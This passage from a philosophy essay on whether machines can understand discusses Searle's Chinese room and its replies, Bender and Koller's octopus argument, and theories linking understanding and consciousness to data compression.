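If both are true, strong AI is false. Searle still accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that do. He holds that understanding depends on physical powers of the brain that other materials might share but a program alone cannot supply.

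According to the *systems reply*, the man is only a part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do every step in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

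In a draft letter about this version, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) calls the man's usual personality Man1 and the one produced by the memorised rules Man2, and says that Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't. David Cole suggests asking the man in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would come from the program and would not describe him. Jack Copeland adds that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. So something in the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

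Searle objects that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the system gives the right answers, which his example is supposed to show isn't enough. By that standard, he says, his stomach might understand things too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. This is a good objection to a definition based on ability, but it is weaker against one based on what is inside the system, because a stomach contains no model of hamburgers that it could use to infer anything.

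### What is in the rule book

Searle allows the room "any formal program you like", but the three definitions give different results for different programs.

| Rule book | Compression | Causal model | Latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of conversations | No, because it is as long as the conversations | No, because it cannot work out what a change would lead to | No, because nothing in it stands for a hamburger |
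| A compact program that predicts text | Yes for the text, but for restaurants only if it saves bits on what happens in them | Not necessarily, because it may use only correlations | Only if some of its states stand for what the text is about |
| A causal model of restaurants, with rules for translating to and from Chinese | Yes, if it is shorter than a list of cases | Yes, if it is right about interventions | Yes, if its variables stand for things in restaurants |

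The third book might have a variable for whether the hamburger is burned, linked to whether the customer pays. If somebody asks what would have happened if the hamburger had been good, the man changes a symbol and follows the links, without knowing what he is calculating. Schank's own definition was close to this, since he counted a program as understanding a story if it could build "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" that represented the events.

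Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, conclude that a mind must compress what it knows, because the first book, like Block's machine, could never be built. But this doesn't answer Searle's objection, because he would learn no more Chinese from the second or third book than from the first.

The man doesn't understand under any of the three definitions, as Searle argued. He can't use the variable for burned hamburgers when he orders his own lunch, because he doesn't know what it is. But the man and the third book together can meet all three definitions, whether or not he memorises the book. Searle can therefore be right about the man and his critics right about the system, if we specify who understands what. They would still disagree about whether the variable is about hamburgers or is just a mark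 on paper.

### From symbols to meaning

Searle later gave a broader argument with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they work only on the shapes of symbols.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Form alone is not enough for content.

Searle concludes that a program alone is not enough for a mind. David Chalmers parodies this argument by saying that recipes are also purely formal and that form alone is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. The parody works because following a recipe has physical effects, as does running a program. But a cake also needs flour, and Searle could say that a mind also needs something the brain supplies.

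The *robot reply* is to give the computer a camera and limbs, so that real objects, such as hamburgers, affect its symbols. Searle answers that the camera would just send more symbols into the room, and that the man needn't know where they came from. Jerry Fodor thinks this shows only that a man in the middle is the wrong sort of connection to the world, not that every connection would fail. People who make the robot reply concede that the program isn't enough by itself. If they are right, two systems with the same program could differ in what they understand because only one has had the right contact with the world.

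### The right history

Chen and colleagues treat history as an optional requirement that we can add to either a model-based or an ability-based definition. Under this requirement, the thing understood must have helped to produce the model or ability in the right way. For example, if an image classifier labels a picture "class 949", we can find out what it has recognised by looking at the training pictures for that class, which show strawberries.

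In another of their examples, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. It has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If we think the therapist understands only Alex, the reason must be its history, because its description is equally short for both patients and would predict both equally well. History here seems to determine whom the model is about, not how good it is. The latent-variable definition can already include this if we hold that a state's content depends on its past.

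In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that language models lack the contact with the world that understanding requires. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies very well, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can pass as B by offering general praise. Then A reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has no useful advice to give.

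Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the words, so it cannot learn that relation. The same would hold for a language model trained only on text.

The bear example is the less convincing part of the argument. The octopus has seen only two people's messages, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of text and now give sensible advice about bears and sticks. But Bender and Koller could still say that such a model doesn't know what it is talking about.

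One reply is that text is itself a form of contact with the world. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community of speakers that goes back to people who did. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers extend this to language models, whose training text came from people with the right connections. On this view, the octopus can refer to coconuts because it learned the word from A and B. Critics answer that reference also requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

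### Can text fix what words refer to?

Another reply is that the patterns in a long text leave room for only one sensible interpretation. In a 1990 article, Searle said that he could equally well interpret the symbols in the room as chess moves, and that somebody else could interpret them as stock-market predictions. McCarthy answers with an argument from code-breaking. If we interpret the Chinese character for "dog" as "IBM", we may be able to make one sentence fit. But the character must still mean "IBM" in the next sentence, and the other characters must also keep the meanings we gave them, so the text soon stops making sense.

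We can estimate how quickly this happens for a cipher that replaces each letter of English with another. There are 26! possible keys, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but McCarthy puts the information in English at about one bit per letter. Each coded letter therefore provides about 3.7 bits of evidence about the key, so about 24 letters should be enough. McCarthy's figure is about 20. We could still turn a Chinese conversation into stock-market predictions by inventing a special language, but its rules would be about as long as the conversation, so they would fail the MDL rule for the same reason that a lookup table does.

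However, a code-breaker already knows English, and the octopus knows no language to translate into. McCarthy's own account of how children learn also relies on more than words, which are all the octopus has. In another draft letter, McCarthy says that a child can work out that "doggie" means the dog and not the pointing finger because speech, gesture and situation together have essentially one interpretation.

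In *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) argues that text alone can produce a weak form of reference. In 2023, Thibaut Giraud asked a model trained only on text to draw a sheep with simple graphics commands, and the result was recognisable. ChatGPT has also given sensible instructions for stacking a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. Both are good signs that text carries information about the shapes and weights of things. But structure alone may not determine which label belongs to which property. In the object world, we could swap mass and charge without affecting the fit. The real world is much less symmetrical, so linking a few words directly to things might be enough to determine what the rest refer to.

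### Conscious imagining

Chen and colleagues also treat experience as an optional requirement. One of their examples is the fact that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. Someone may know this number but understand it much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. We can turn the example into an argument:

1. Someone who pictures the ball and the peppercorn understands something that a person who knows only the number does not.
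2. Picturing them is a conscious experience.
3. So some understanding requires consciousness.

The conclusion doesn't follow if there is another way to gain the same understanding. The picture helps people relate the number to sizes they know. A system without experience might do this by calculation, for example by working out that the peppercorn should be more than 20 metres from the ball. If something is still missing, it may be the experience itself. Defays reports that Chalmers distinguishes being able to explain something, being able to use it, and having the subjective experience of understanding it. The argument may then show only that this subjective experience requires consciousness, which is true by definition.

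The case for requiring experience is stronger for emotions. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the daughter hasn't felt it, even if she can define the word. Understanding someone's grief may also require knowing what grief is like. Chen and colleagues suggest that understanding love consists in having a model of it, and that experience might be the only way to acquire that model. In that case, the requirement is about the learner's history.

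The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you can answer a question without the experience of understanding it. Somebody asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly answer 12, but your conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. It seems more natural to say that you understood the actual question and had a strange experience than that you misunderstood it and answered correctly by luck.

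### Consciousness as compression

If consciousness is a kind of compression, defining understanding as compression may already cover experience. Maguire and Maguire (2010), in *Consciousness is Data Compression*, conjecture that consciousness and data compression are equivalent, and that the amount of compression a system carries out measures how conscious it is, which would make even a zip program slightly conscious.

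A later version starts from Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is integrated information. In *Is Consciousness Computable?*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014) describe a machine in a candle factory that can recognise a million smells, compared with about 10,000 for a person. It stores each smell separately, so deleting the other 999,999 would not change its response to chocolate. When a person smells chocolate, the experience affects their other memories, and a surgeon could not easily remove it alone.

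Compression also ties information together. If we damage the first bit of an ordinary file, we lose only that bit, but in a perfectly compressed file the damage can ruin everything. Maguire and colleagues therefore measure integration by how little a brain state would help us describe the state that a slightly different experience would have produced. If z is the experience, z′ is the alternative and m gives the resulting brain state, they calculate

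K(m(z) | m(z′)) / K(m(z))

and choose the similar z′ that makes this smallest. A result near 0 means that the memory is easy to edit, and a result of 1 means that the surgeon would have to start again.

They then prove that no computable process can integrate its inputs completely without losing information. Given Amy's brain state, a program could try every possible experience until it found the one that produces this state, replace chocolate with lavender in that experience, and calculate the resulting brain state. Because the program is short, each state is easy to describe given the other. They conclude that either consciousness is not fully unified or no computation can model the brain.

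The proof also shows that, for long inputs that are hard to compress, the measure is close to 0 for every simple computable process that loses no information. A camera therefore scores about the same as a system that compresses well. The measure also ignores how long the search takes, which might be longer than the age of the universe. The brain, moreover, is not as unified as a perfectly compressed file. Maguire and colleagues themselves mention that damage to one area of the cortex can impair the experience of colour, while damage elsewhere affects shape.

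They also suggest that the integration may exist only from an observer's point of view. Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues (2015), in *Compressionism*, call consciousness "not a tangible property, but rather a heuristic" that we use when a system is too complicated to take apart. On that view, Amy could stop being conscious because her surgeon became more skilful. The heuristic may explain why we call other people conscious, but not why Amy experiences anything.

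*Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2016) cites an experiment in which Casali and colleagues stimulated people's brains with magnetic pulses and compressed recordings of the response. The results reliably distinguished people who were awake from people who were asleep or under anaesthesia. However, the experiment measured how well an outside program can compress brain activity, not how much the brain itself compresses. Responses from people who are awake actually compress less.

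Other researchers make weaker claims. Gauvrit and colleagues think that compression is necessary for consciousness but clearly not sufficient, since compressed image files aren't conscious. *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness* (2017) assumes that consciousness exists and uses compression only to explain why experience has structure.

### Consciousness and moral status

Meeting one of the three definitions doesn't show that a system is conscious, unless consciousness and compression are the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could accept that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no language. Defays regards whether language models are conscious as a separate and much harder question.

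If understanding requires experience, then a machine that understands can also feel something. Chen and colleagues say this would raise the question of what we owe to sentient machines, which they leave open. The question arises because of the experience, so evidence that Othello-GPT represents a board has no bearing on whether we could harm it. What a system understands can still matter morally to other people. For example, whether a clinic should let an AI system prescribe drugs for anxiety may depend on how well the system understands anxiety, even if it has never felt any.
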